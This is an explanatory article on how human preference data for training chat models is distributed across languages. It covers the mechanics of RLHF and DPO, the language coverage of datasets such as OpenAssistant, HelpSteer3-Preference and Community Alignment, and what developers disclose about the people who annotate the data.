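# How human preference data is distributed across the world's languages

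## What is human preference data, and how does it shape a model?

Human preference data records people's judgments about which of two or more answers to the same prompt (the text a user types) is better. AI developers use it to train and test chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each judgment that one answer is better than another is called a preference comparison, and a collection of them is a preference dataset. The paid or volunteer judges are called annotators. Most publicly available comparisons are in English. A few other languages have some, and most of the world's languages have almost none, especially low-resource languages, which have little digital text or annotated data regardless of how many people speak them.

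Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write out a complete rule for what makes an answer good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. The best-known way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest systems.

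### From one comparison to a trained model

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 further prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

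A user might ask a model, "I have just got my first job. Should I move out of my parents' home?" The model runs twice, with some randomness, and produces two answers. Answer A recommends renting a room, because independence is worth the cost. Answer B recommends staying, sharing household expenses and settling the matter with the parents. An annotator reads both, consults the developer's guidelines and picks one of the answers.

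Projects set up this step differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia with over 40,000 pairs of answers, each pair written by two different models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written, in 35 languages. The OpenAssistant team suspected that using human-written replies partly explained why RLHF improved their models less than it had improved InstructGPT, whose annotators had ranked a model's own output. Many developers buy comparisons from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Other comparisons come from an arena, a public website where visitors put their own prompt to two anonymous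 models and vote for the better answer.

Developers usually keep only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one for training. Lambert notes that even when annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer, developers often reduce the mark to a simple choice between the two. He adds that the chosen answer need not be good, since the annotator only preferred it to the alternative shown.

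The comparison now goes to the reward model. This is typically a language model to which developers have attached a small final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

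Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores, or rewards, that the reward model assigns to A and B as replies to x. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number. P(A over B) is the resulting probability that an annotator prefers A.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))), so only the difference between the scores, called the margin, matters. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 1 means 73% of choices should go to A, and a margin of 2 means 88% should. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the share preferring A divided by the share preferring B.

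Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected). This is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen answer a 90% probability, but about 2.3 if it gave 10%, which leads to a much larger correction.

The last stage of RLHF doesn't require annotators. The chat model answers new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point, since the reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it has already scored. An annotator's choice between two answers can therefore affect replies to prompts that no annotator read, including prompts in languages that no annotator speaks.

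*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much more probable it is under the current chat model than under a frozen earlier copy, and DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the rejected answer currently has the higher score. DPO uses the same kind of training record as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

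### Five meanings of "the language of the data"

A statement such as "this dataset is 20% non-English" can refer to the language of the prompts, the language of the answers, the annotators' first language, or the language of the guidelines and the annotators' written reasons. People also use the annotators' country as a stand-in for any of these. These five mostly match in a typical English-only project staffed in the United States, but they often differ elsewhere.

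Under the guidelines for Nvidia's dataset, for example, a German-speaking annotator should accept a task with the prompt "Please tell me the full story of Hansel and Gretel. Answer in German." The annotator compares two German answers and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 English words. Suppose this annotator grew up speaking Turkish and now lives in Austria.

| Meaning of "language" | In this comparison | Part of the reward model's input? |
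|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | English | Yes |
| Language of the answers | German | Yes |
| Language of the annotator's upbringing | Turkish | No |
| Language of the guidelines and justifications | English | No |
| Annotator's country | Austria | No |

A dataset's language column has room for one entry, and for this comparison either English or German would be defensible.

The mismatch also occurs in ordinary cases. The programming part of the same dataset has English prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that 25% of its annotators were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. In the general-purpose part, also in English, 57% were in the United States. For InstructGPT, more than 96% of the data was English, but of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues add that contractors sometimes used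 a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

Guidelines carry the developer's views into every annotator's choice. OpenAI, for instance, told contractors not to take "football" to mean American football. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that they were training the model partly on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled the doubtful cases.

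The last column of the table matters most for training. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. A reward model can detect that a prompt is in Bengali, but if a Bengali speaker judges two English answers, the standard training record does not distinguish that choice from a Texan's.

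### What pooling does to a minority's preferences

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people compare answers A and B to the earlier question about leaving the parents' home. Answer A recommends moving out. Of the 900 people who compare the answers in English, 60% (540) prefer A. Of the 100 who do so in another language, only 20% (20) prefer it. In total, A gets 560 of the 1,000 votes, or 56%.

| Group | Comparisons | Share preferring A | Margin for A |
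|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 60% | +0.41 |
| Other language | 100 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 56% | +0.24 |

A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups does best by learning the pooled margin, +0.24, for both. Its prediction is then off by four percentage points for the English group and by 36 points for the other group, where it also favours the wrong answer. With these shares, the smaller group would need to supply more than 300 comparisons, a quarter of the enlarged total, before the pooled margin favoured B.

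If the smaller group wrote and read in its own language, the reward model could tell the two groups apart and could learn +0.41 for English and −1.39 for the other language. It would have only 100 examples for the second figure, but that is enough for a single pair of answers. The usual 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to −0.9, so B is clearly ahead. With ten comparisons, two of them for A, the interval would run from about −2.9 to +0.2, and an even split would still be possible. Real datasets are closer to the ten-comparison case because they spread their comparisons over thousands of different prompts, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. A hundred comparisons in a language may mean one each on a hundred subjects, so the model has to fill the gaps with what it learned elsewhere. Cross-lingual transfer, improvement in one language that comes from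 training on data in another, often makes this sensible, but in this example it would carry over the wrong preference.

The next stage of training can amplify even a small margin such as +0.24. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, RLHF multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp(β × margin), where β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. If the chat model originally gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 56% of the time with β at 1, which matches the pooled vote, and 92% of the time with β at 10. Because the model has no access to the annotators' language, it gives A 92% of the time even to the group in which four out of five people preferred B.

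Two common ways of cleaning the data remove disagreement between annotators. Many developers replace the split vote on a pair with the majority's choice before training, so a 56 to 44 split in favor of response A is recorded as a win for A. Nvidia's team dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgments differed widely, reasoning that such tasks were too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it may also remove pairs on which people disagree because they were brought up differently.

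Actual reward models also do not reproduce vote shares as neatly as the arithmetic implies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave disputed pairs margins about as large as those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. A real system might well learn a margin larger than +0.24 here.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training pools preferences among more than two candidate answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks answers by the average probability that each one beats the alternatives. It reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell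 Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose information they rely on to pay for college. A language community with a small share of the comparisons is in the same position as the poorer students whenever its preferences differ from the majority's.

### What else trains a current model

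Human comparisons are one of several inputs to a model, which gets most of its knowledge of a language from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In this stage it learns vocabulary, grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave. Rafailov and colleagues describe the later training as selecting desired behaviour from this very wide knowledge and set of abilities. After pretraining, written demonstrations, such as those InstructGPT's contractors wrote, teach the model to answer a request instead of continuing the text.

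Some comparisons now come from AI feedback, in which a model makes the preference judgments instead of a person, sometimes by applying written principles. A language model that developers prompt to grade or compare answers is called an LLM judge. UltraFeedback, an English dataset from 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its judge.

For other tasks, developers don't need a human judge because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. A sum that is right in English is also right in Hausa, so this kind of training depends much less on whose judgment the developer collects. It does not cover questions like the one about the parents' home. Wang and colleagues observe that even teams training on checkable answers in mathematics and programming stress the need for human feedback on tasks that a program cannot check.

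Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is unknown. Collecting human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and he says many teams new to RLHF skip it and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

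## Which languages do the public preference datasets contain?

In April 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, one of the first large open collections of preference comparisons for chat assistants. All 169,352 of its comparisons are in English, and most releases over the next three years or so were also English-only. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia list nine general-purpose preference datasets released from April 2022 to March 2025, some labeled by humans and some by AI. Only two of them, OpenAssistant and Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, include other languages.

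Among later releases, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with annotators in five countries. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, includes a small set of comparisons in 47 language varieties. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes from its text arena, and *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes votes on models that search the web before answering. The table also includes PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Zhang and colleagues call the most diverse open one before their own.

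| Dataset | Unit counted | Size | Languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | comparisons | 169,352 | 1 | 100% |
| PRISM | comparisons | 27,172 | almost all English | 99% |
| OpenAssistant | messages | 161,443 | 35 | 45% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | pairs of answers | 40,476 | 14 | 80% |
| Community Alignment | comparisons | 233,319 | 5 | 34% |
| Arena 140k | votes | about 140,000 | over 100 | about 52% |
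| Search Arena | votes | 12,652 | 71 | 56–58% of prompts |
| MENLO | pairs of answers | 6,423 | 47 varieties | near-even split among varieties |

Six of the eight datasets together hold roughly 620,000 judgments, about 62% of them in English. Without Community Alignment, the English share would be about 80%. These figures exclude OpenAssistant, whose size is given in messages rather than judgments, and MENLO, which is too small to change them much.

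The English share has fallen, but the gain has gone to very few languages. Two thirds of the non-English judgments in that sum come from Community Alignment, all in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the French government's arena had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026. Adding those votes to the sum would bring English below half, but most of that gain would go to French.

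Recruiting diverse annotators does not guarantee data in many languages. PRISM had 1,500 annotators and aimed for demographic balance, but only about 270 of its comparisons are in a language other than English.

### How each dataset got its languages

The mix of languages in OpenAssistant depended on which volunteers took part. Volunteers wrote opening prompts, and a lottery selected which ones to continue. Other volunteers then wrote replies, continued the conversation as the user, flagged spam, rated quality and ranked competing replies. More than 13,500 people took part, encouraged by points and leaderboards. OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* (2023) lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together 71% of the total, followed by 9,089 in Russian.

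The project grew out of an English-speaking open-source community, which explains the English share. Kilcher and colleagues credit the Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community, so the 27% figure is poor evidence of how much Spanish speakers use chatbots. A small number of heavy contributors also supplied a large part of the dataset. In a language with a few hundred messages, one such person could account for most of them.

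Nvidia's team took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023, and kept the languages in roughly the same proportions. The multilingual part has 8,063 of the dataset's 40,476 samples. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that part, or about 2,435 samples, which is 6% of the whole dataset. Korean, French and Spanish have a little over 800 samples each. Indonesian, the smallest of the 13 languages, makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part, or about 170 samples, which is 0.4% of the whole dataset.

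A project devoted to one language can collect far more pairs than that. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) describes IndoPref, for which people compared five models' answers to 522 Indonesian prompts. Five answers allow ten pairs per prompt, and the dataset has 4,099 pairs. This is about 24 times Nvidia's Indonesian count, although IndoPref covers only about three times as many prompts.

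The visitors to an arena determine which languages its data contains. Anugraha and colleagues, who used the Arena 140k release to train a multilingual reward model, report 126 languages in it, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. Polish therefore has about 14,000 votes, compared with fewer than 180 samples in Nvidia's dataset. It is unclear why Polish has twice as many votes as Chinese, and the pattern may not last. In Search Arena, which ran on the same website in the spring of 2025, partly during the same weeks, Russian was second with 11 or 12% and Chinese third with 7%.

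The numbers fall quickly after the leading languages. Of Search Arena's 71 languages, 41 have fewer than ten conversations each. Anugraha and colleagues filtered the Arena votes down to about 20,000 training examples. They kept only votes that a large model judged correctly both when working in English and when working in the language of the prompt, and dropped those that a smaller model found easy. They then grouped languages by how much data exists for them, and the 21 languages in the three classes with the least data had 33 examples in total. The filter probably exaggerates the shortage, because it removes votes the large model misjudges, and the model is more likely to misjudge votes in languages it handles badly.

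Two teams at Meta chose their datasets' languages in advance. Community Alignment has roughly 154,000 non-English comparisons in four languages, an average of more than 38,000 each. MENLO's 6,423 pairs are spread about evenly across 47 language varieties, or around 137 each. These varieties include several kinds of English, European and South American versions of Spanish and Portuguese, and romanised spellings of languages that normally use another script, so they represent fewer than 47 separate languages.

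MENLO's prompts have local content because native speakers adapted English templates to their own region. One template is about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. At least three annotators, chosen by similar criteria, then graded each of two answers from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher grade counts as preferred. Whitehouse and colleagues trained LLM judges on all the varieties together, which makes sense with so few pairs in each. Testing a judge on a single variety is harder because they held out fewer than 1,800 pairs for testing, about 38 per variety. With 38 pairs, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points.

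### Three baselines for "too much English"

Whether English is overrepresented depends on the population used for comparison. Common estimates are that about 1.5 billion people, a little under a fifth of the world's population, speak English, and that fewer than 400 million, about 5%, learned it as a first language. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) gives the English share of internet users as 25.9% and credits the figure to the International Telecommunication Union.

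Chatbot use is harder to measure, because companies hold most of the logs. Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chats from LMSYS, the research group that started the arena now run by LMArena. Of these, 458 (76.3%) were in English, 11 in Chinese and 10 in Spanish, with one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Even with a sample this small, a single conversation makes it unlikely that a language's true share is above 1%, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each account for more than 4% of internet users.

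LMSYS-Chat-1M does not fully support Zahra and colleagues' conclusion that arena rankings reflect what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The dataset consists of chat logs without votes, so its language mix may differ from that of the people who voted. English accounts for 52% of the votes in the 2025 release, a much smaller share than in the chat logs.

The next table sets these two baselines beside two of the datasets. All figures are percentages.

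| Language | Internet users | LMSYS-Chat-1M sample | OpenAssistant messages | HelpSteer3 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 76.3 | 44.6 | 80.1 |
| Chinese | 19.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 7.9 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 2.0 |
| Arabic | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hindi | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Indonesian | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| French | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

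Whether a language is overrepresented depends on the baseline. English makes up 52% of the Arena votes, which is about ten times its share of native speakers, nearly three times its share of all speakers and twice its share of internet users, but only two thirds of its share of the chat logs. Chinese makes up 6% of Nvidia's dataset, which is less than a third of its share of internet users but more than three times its share of the chat logs.

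The logs are probably the weakest of the three baselines. If a model answers badly in Hindi, Hindi speakers who know English will switch to English and others may give up, so the logs will show little demand for Hindi. The logs also come from a research group's website, whose visitors may not resemble chatbot users in general. A developer who only wants to please existing users could still justify using the logs. Speaker counts can overstate demand, since they include many people who are not online and count bilingual people once for each language. The internet-user figures seem a reasonable compromise, though they assign each person to a single language, and more than 11% of Search Arena prompts are multilingual.

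### Large languages with very little data

OpenAssistant has 82 messages in Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, and 947 in Basque, which has fewer than a million. It has 2,260 messages in Catalan, more than three times the 666 in Arabic, and 72 in Persian, only slightly more than the 59 in Esperanto. Hindi, Urdu, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Hausa are absent from both OpenAssistant's list and the 13 languages in the multilingual part of Nvidia's dataset. Arabic is also missing from those 13 languages and from Community Alignment.

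Almost all public preference data in Hindi comes from Community Alignment, without which Hindi would be about as poorly supplied as Urdu. Hindi may have more public comparisons than Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the Hindi count separately. They collected their Indian data in both Hindi and English and give only the combined non-English share for the whole dataset.

A few smaller datasets add a little coverage. Whitehouse and colleagues list Pariksha, a 2024 evaluation set for ten Indian languages built on 200 prompts. Its annotators agreed with each other less than MENLO's did, scoring 0.54 against 0.84 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. *CAPO* (2025) turns existing human corrections of machine translations into preference data, with the corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one. Its comparisons cover Arabic, Turkish,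 Ukrainian and Vietnamese, among other languages. A model can learn from these to write more correctly in those languages, but they contain no judgments about whether to stay in one's parents' home or how blunt a piece of advice should be.

People may have collected comparisons in a language even if the main datasets don't include it. Single-language projects such as IndoPref are easy to overlook, and arenas collect at least a few votes in most widely spoken languages.

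### Where the counts mislead

A comparison needs two replies to the same prompt, but 52,159 of OpenAssistant's messages, nearly a third of the dataset, are opening prompts still waiting in the lottery without a reply. If Bengali follows the dataset's overall proportions, its 82 messages include about 35 replies, so there may be very few usable Bengali comparisons.

Only about half of Search Arena's 24,069 conversations have a vote. On LMArena, visitors can call a tie or reject both answers, and neither outcome is strictly a preference comparison. They can also vote repeatedly as a conversation continues, and one visitor cast 118 votes. LMArena counts only the first vote of each session when it reports the language mix of its recent data, so that frequent voters don't skew it.

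Ties also reduce the number of usable multilingual samples in Nvidia's dataset. Annotators' verdicts on these samples cluster around a tie, whereas in the other parts of the dataset they mostly favour one answer clearly. Wang and colleagues left tied samples out when they trained their reward models, so they used fewer than 8,063 multilingual samples. They suggest that Scale AI, the data vendor for the other parts, may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the older multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers more alike.

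By contrast, Community Alignment's count of 233,319 comparisons understates the dataset's size. Its annotators picked one answer out of four, so each pick implies three pairwise preferences. The dataset appears to count each pick as one comparison, since the median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations of two to four turns. Counting pairs, as HH-RLHF does, would raise the total to about 700,000.

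Translated benchmarks can inflate a language's total without adding any judgments from its speakers. M-RewardBench has 66,787 pairs in 23 languages, produced by running an English benchmark of about 3,000 pairs through Google Translate and having people filter the results. The preferences come from the English original.

Language labels can be wrong. Arenas attract too many prompts for people to label, so software does it, and the available tools disagree. GitHub's *Accelerating researchers and developers building multilingual AI with a new open dataset* describes a release that keeps the output of three language classifiers side by side, because they cover different languages and differ in how reliable their confidence scores are, especially for lower-resource languages. Such errors distort the counts for rare languages most. Suppose a classifier mislabels one English prompt in a thousand.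 The Arena release has roughly 70,000 English prompts, so this would create about 70 false entries, scattered over languages that may have only one or two real ones. A claim that a dataset covers 126 languages is therefore somewhat doubtful, while the shares of English or Polish are fairly reliable.

A language's reported share also depends on which prompts are included in the total. Miroyan and colleagues give Search Arena's English share as 58.3% in one place and 56.4% in another. Their Russian and Chinese shares differ by about the same factor, as would be expected if one of the counts left roughly 3% of the prompts out of the total. Reported sizes of the Arena release also vary. LMArena announced 140,000 conversations, Anugraha and colleagues started from 135,634, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287.

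These discrepancies are small compared with the data that nobody outside the companies can count. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes of all kinds on the platform, so the 2025 text release contains less than 0.2% of them. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cited an estimate that Meta had spent about 8 million dollars on preference data for its Llama 2 model, and noted that the dataset was not available. Academic work has the same gap on a smaller scale. *CAPO* found that none of the multilingual preference datasets created in four earlier papers was public. The private collections could be more multilingual than the public ones or less so.

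Researchers also overlook some public datasets. In a February 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAssistant is the only other open multilingual dataset of human preferences they know of. But Nvidia had released HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' own company had released MENLO that September. Whitehouse and colleagues compare MENLO with five other multilingual datasets, but not with OpenAssistant or HelpSteer3-Preference. A developer relying on these two papers could miss the more than 800 Korean comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference.

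## Who are the annotators, and what do AI developers disclose?

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has the fullest public record of where annotators live. Wang and colleagues report that more than 6,400 people worked on it, and they publish each country's share of the annotators for each of the dataset's four parts. They count 77 countries and regions, but the true number is a little lower because Britain and Greece each appear under two country codes.

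| Part of the dataset | Samples | Largest shares of annotators | US, Britain, Canada and Australia together |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | US 57.3%, Britain 16.9%, Canada 10.8%, Australia 3.3% | 88% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | US 58.9%, Britain 17.0%, Canada 10.2% | 89% |
| Code | 8,857 | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4%, Canada 6.8% | 36% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0%, US 5.6% | 14% |

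Annotators in Egypt, the Palestinian territories, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates make up 24% of the Code part's workforce, almost as large a share as those in the United States. Yet the dataset contains no Arabic, and no Hindi either, despite the many annotators in India. The guidelines told Code annotators to flag and skip any task that required fluency in a language other than English, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has no programming prompts in other languages.

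So a diverse workforce need not produce data in diverse languages, and it may not bring in diverse norms either. The English-language workforce is most international in the Code part, where culture probably matters least, since whether a function works doesn't depend on where the annotator lives. Questions like the one about leaving the parents' home belong in the General part, where almost nine in ten annotators live in four rich English-speaking countries. If the annotators in each country did a proportionate share of the work, people in those four countries judged about 62% of the whole dataset.

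The Multilingual part's annotators are spread much more widely, but the table doesn't break down their countries by language. Spain has 3.4% of the annotators and the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America have 7.6%, so most of the Spanish comparisons probably come from Latin America. Benin has 2.1%, more than Portugal or Austria, and its annotators probably judged French. Nearly 4% of the annotators live in sub-Saharan Africa, though none of the 13 languages is African.

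The Chinese data is harder to interpret. Chinese accounts for 30% of the multilingual samples, while mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together have 21% of the annotators. Either these annotators each completed more samples than average or many Chinese speakers worked from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not separate Simplified from Traditional Chinese when they chose prompts, so a single "Chinese" label covers people who live under very different political systems. Annotators for the multilingual part had to be fluent in the relevant language and justify their choices in English. The English requirement excludes people who speak only Korean or only Vietnamese, who may well differ from their bilingual neighbours in age, schooling and outlook.

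### What the early papers reported

The companies that built the first chat models of this kind published less about their annotators than Nvidia, but more than most companies publish today. OpenAI surveyed its annotators as early as 2020, when it trained a model to summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 21 people answered the survey, 45% of them American and 30% Filipino.

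In the InstructGPT survey two years later, only three of the 19 respondents (17%) were American. The survey was voluntary, and fewer than half of the contractors took part. The fall in the American share may be real, but these numbers are too small to establish it. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not first language, which would have been the most useful for this subject.

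*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment work, reports that 53% of the InstructGPT contractors were based in Southeast Asia. That figure is actually the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some Bangladeshi respondents may have picked Southeast Asian as the closest option.

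Nationality is also a weak guide to the norms these contractors applied, because OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues explain that candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, and that the team compared the results with its own labels, usually requiring 75% agreement. The team also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech, since it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

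A test in the same paper is consistent with this. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and measured how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was about 70 to 72% whether or not a reward model had trained on an annotator's own group. This suggests that the reward models generalize across InstructGPT's own workforce, but it doesn't show that annotators everywhere are interchangeable, because everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening.

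Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had the clearest language rule of the early projects. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that they accepted only native English speakers who lived in the United Kingdom and had at least an undergraduate degree. 81% of participants described themselves as white.

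Even this uniform group agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement presumably came from carelessness or from answers too similar to separate, but the figure is still a useful baseline. If a Hindi-speaking group and an English-speaking group disagree about a third of the time, culture isn't necessarily the reason, because graduates in one country who share a first language can disagree as much.

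Anthropic described its annotators in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset. It gave its high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The other fifteen or so were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they usually supplied 80 to 85% of the select group's comparisons in a given week. A larger group of US-based MTurk workers mainly tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour.

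Anthropic surveyed both groups of workers about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but the published results don't include language or nationality. One of the 115 general workers who answered and one of the 28 select workers described themselves as Hispanic. About a fifth of the US population is Hispanic, so this workforce did not represent even Americans well. Chalkidis describes all of Anthropic's workers as US-based, but Anthropic's paper gives a country only for those on MTurk, so those on Upwork could have lived anywhere.

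*Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons collected by Meta, over eight times as many as HH-RLHF contains, but discloses far less about the people who made them. Candidates took tests on grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics. Chalkidis points out that this description concerns the people who wrote demonstrations, and that the annotators who compared answers may have taken different tests or none. He found no figures on the number of annotators or their demographics. The omission is strange because Meta observed, when buying demonstrations, that different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, which suggests that it matters who does the work.

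Meta also reused other developers' comparisons. To train the reward model that scored the safety of Llama 2's answers, it combined its own comparisons with all of Anthropic's nearly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers whom Anthropic had recruited in the United States therefore helped decide what counted as a safe answer for Llama 2, though even a complete list of Meta's own annotators would have left them out.

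### What the companies have disclosed since then

Chalkidis searched the public documents for six families of models, up to September 2025, for ten kinds of information, including how each developer hired and prepared its annotators. Most of what he found came from the early papers, as later documents mostly cover test scores and new abilities. The table shows what he found about the people who make preference comparisons. The information on Mistral comes from a note explaining why he left it out of the main survey.

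| Developer | Models | What the documents disclose about preference annotators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Nothing beyond the InstructGPT account |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 4 | Several outside platforms recruit and manage them; some feedback is not in English |
| Google | Gemini 1 to Gemini 2.5 | Certain projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity |
| Google | Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 | Human raters compared pairs of answers |
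| Meta | Llama 3 and Llama 4 | Vendors supply human data; for Llama 3, annotators could also edit the better answer |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2 to Qwen 3 | Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt |
| Mistral | Mixtral and Magistral | Mixtral trained on a "paired feedback dataset" |

None of these entries includes a country, a named language or a number of annotators. Anthropic's 2023 remark about non-English feedback is the only one that mentions language. It does not specify which languages or how much feedback, so it could describe a few hundred comparisons in French or a million in forty languages. Google's statement about diversity does not mention language or country, and Chalkidis notes that it may not apply to preference data.

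Alibaba comes closest to describing the standard that its annotators apply. For Qwen 2.5, it lists and briefly explains six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing". But a Chinese speaker in Hangzhou and an English speaker in Manila could follow the same criteria and make different choices, and Alibaba does not disclose how it hires or selects its annotators. Mistral barely discusses alignment in its documents. For its reasoning model, Magistral, it limited alignment training to problems with checkable answers, where the annotator's language matters much less.

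AI developers may say little about their annotators because they now rely less on human comparisons for training. Meta wrote that models generated most of the data for Llama 3's post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and Anthropic has relied on AI feedback guided by written principles since its early models. But outsiders can't check this explanation because the companies don't publish how much of their data comes from humans, and commercial secrecy could also explain the lack of disclosure.

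Chalkidis's survey also stops in September 2025, so it doesn't cover what developers have disclosed about their 2026 models. Its six families don't include DeepSeek or Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells multilingual models to businesses. DeepSeek appears in a yearly transparency index from Stanford University and other institutions. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports for the December 2025 edition. The index team had to compile reports for six others, including DeepSeek, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral. Cohere is not in that edition.

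### What outsiders can infer from hiring

Recruitment is the main source of indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, some directly and some through vendors. They reasoned that companies with the strongest models would not pay for human judgments unless those judgments still added something. That seems right, and it suggests that AI feedback had not made annotators unnecessary by then.

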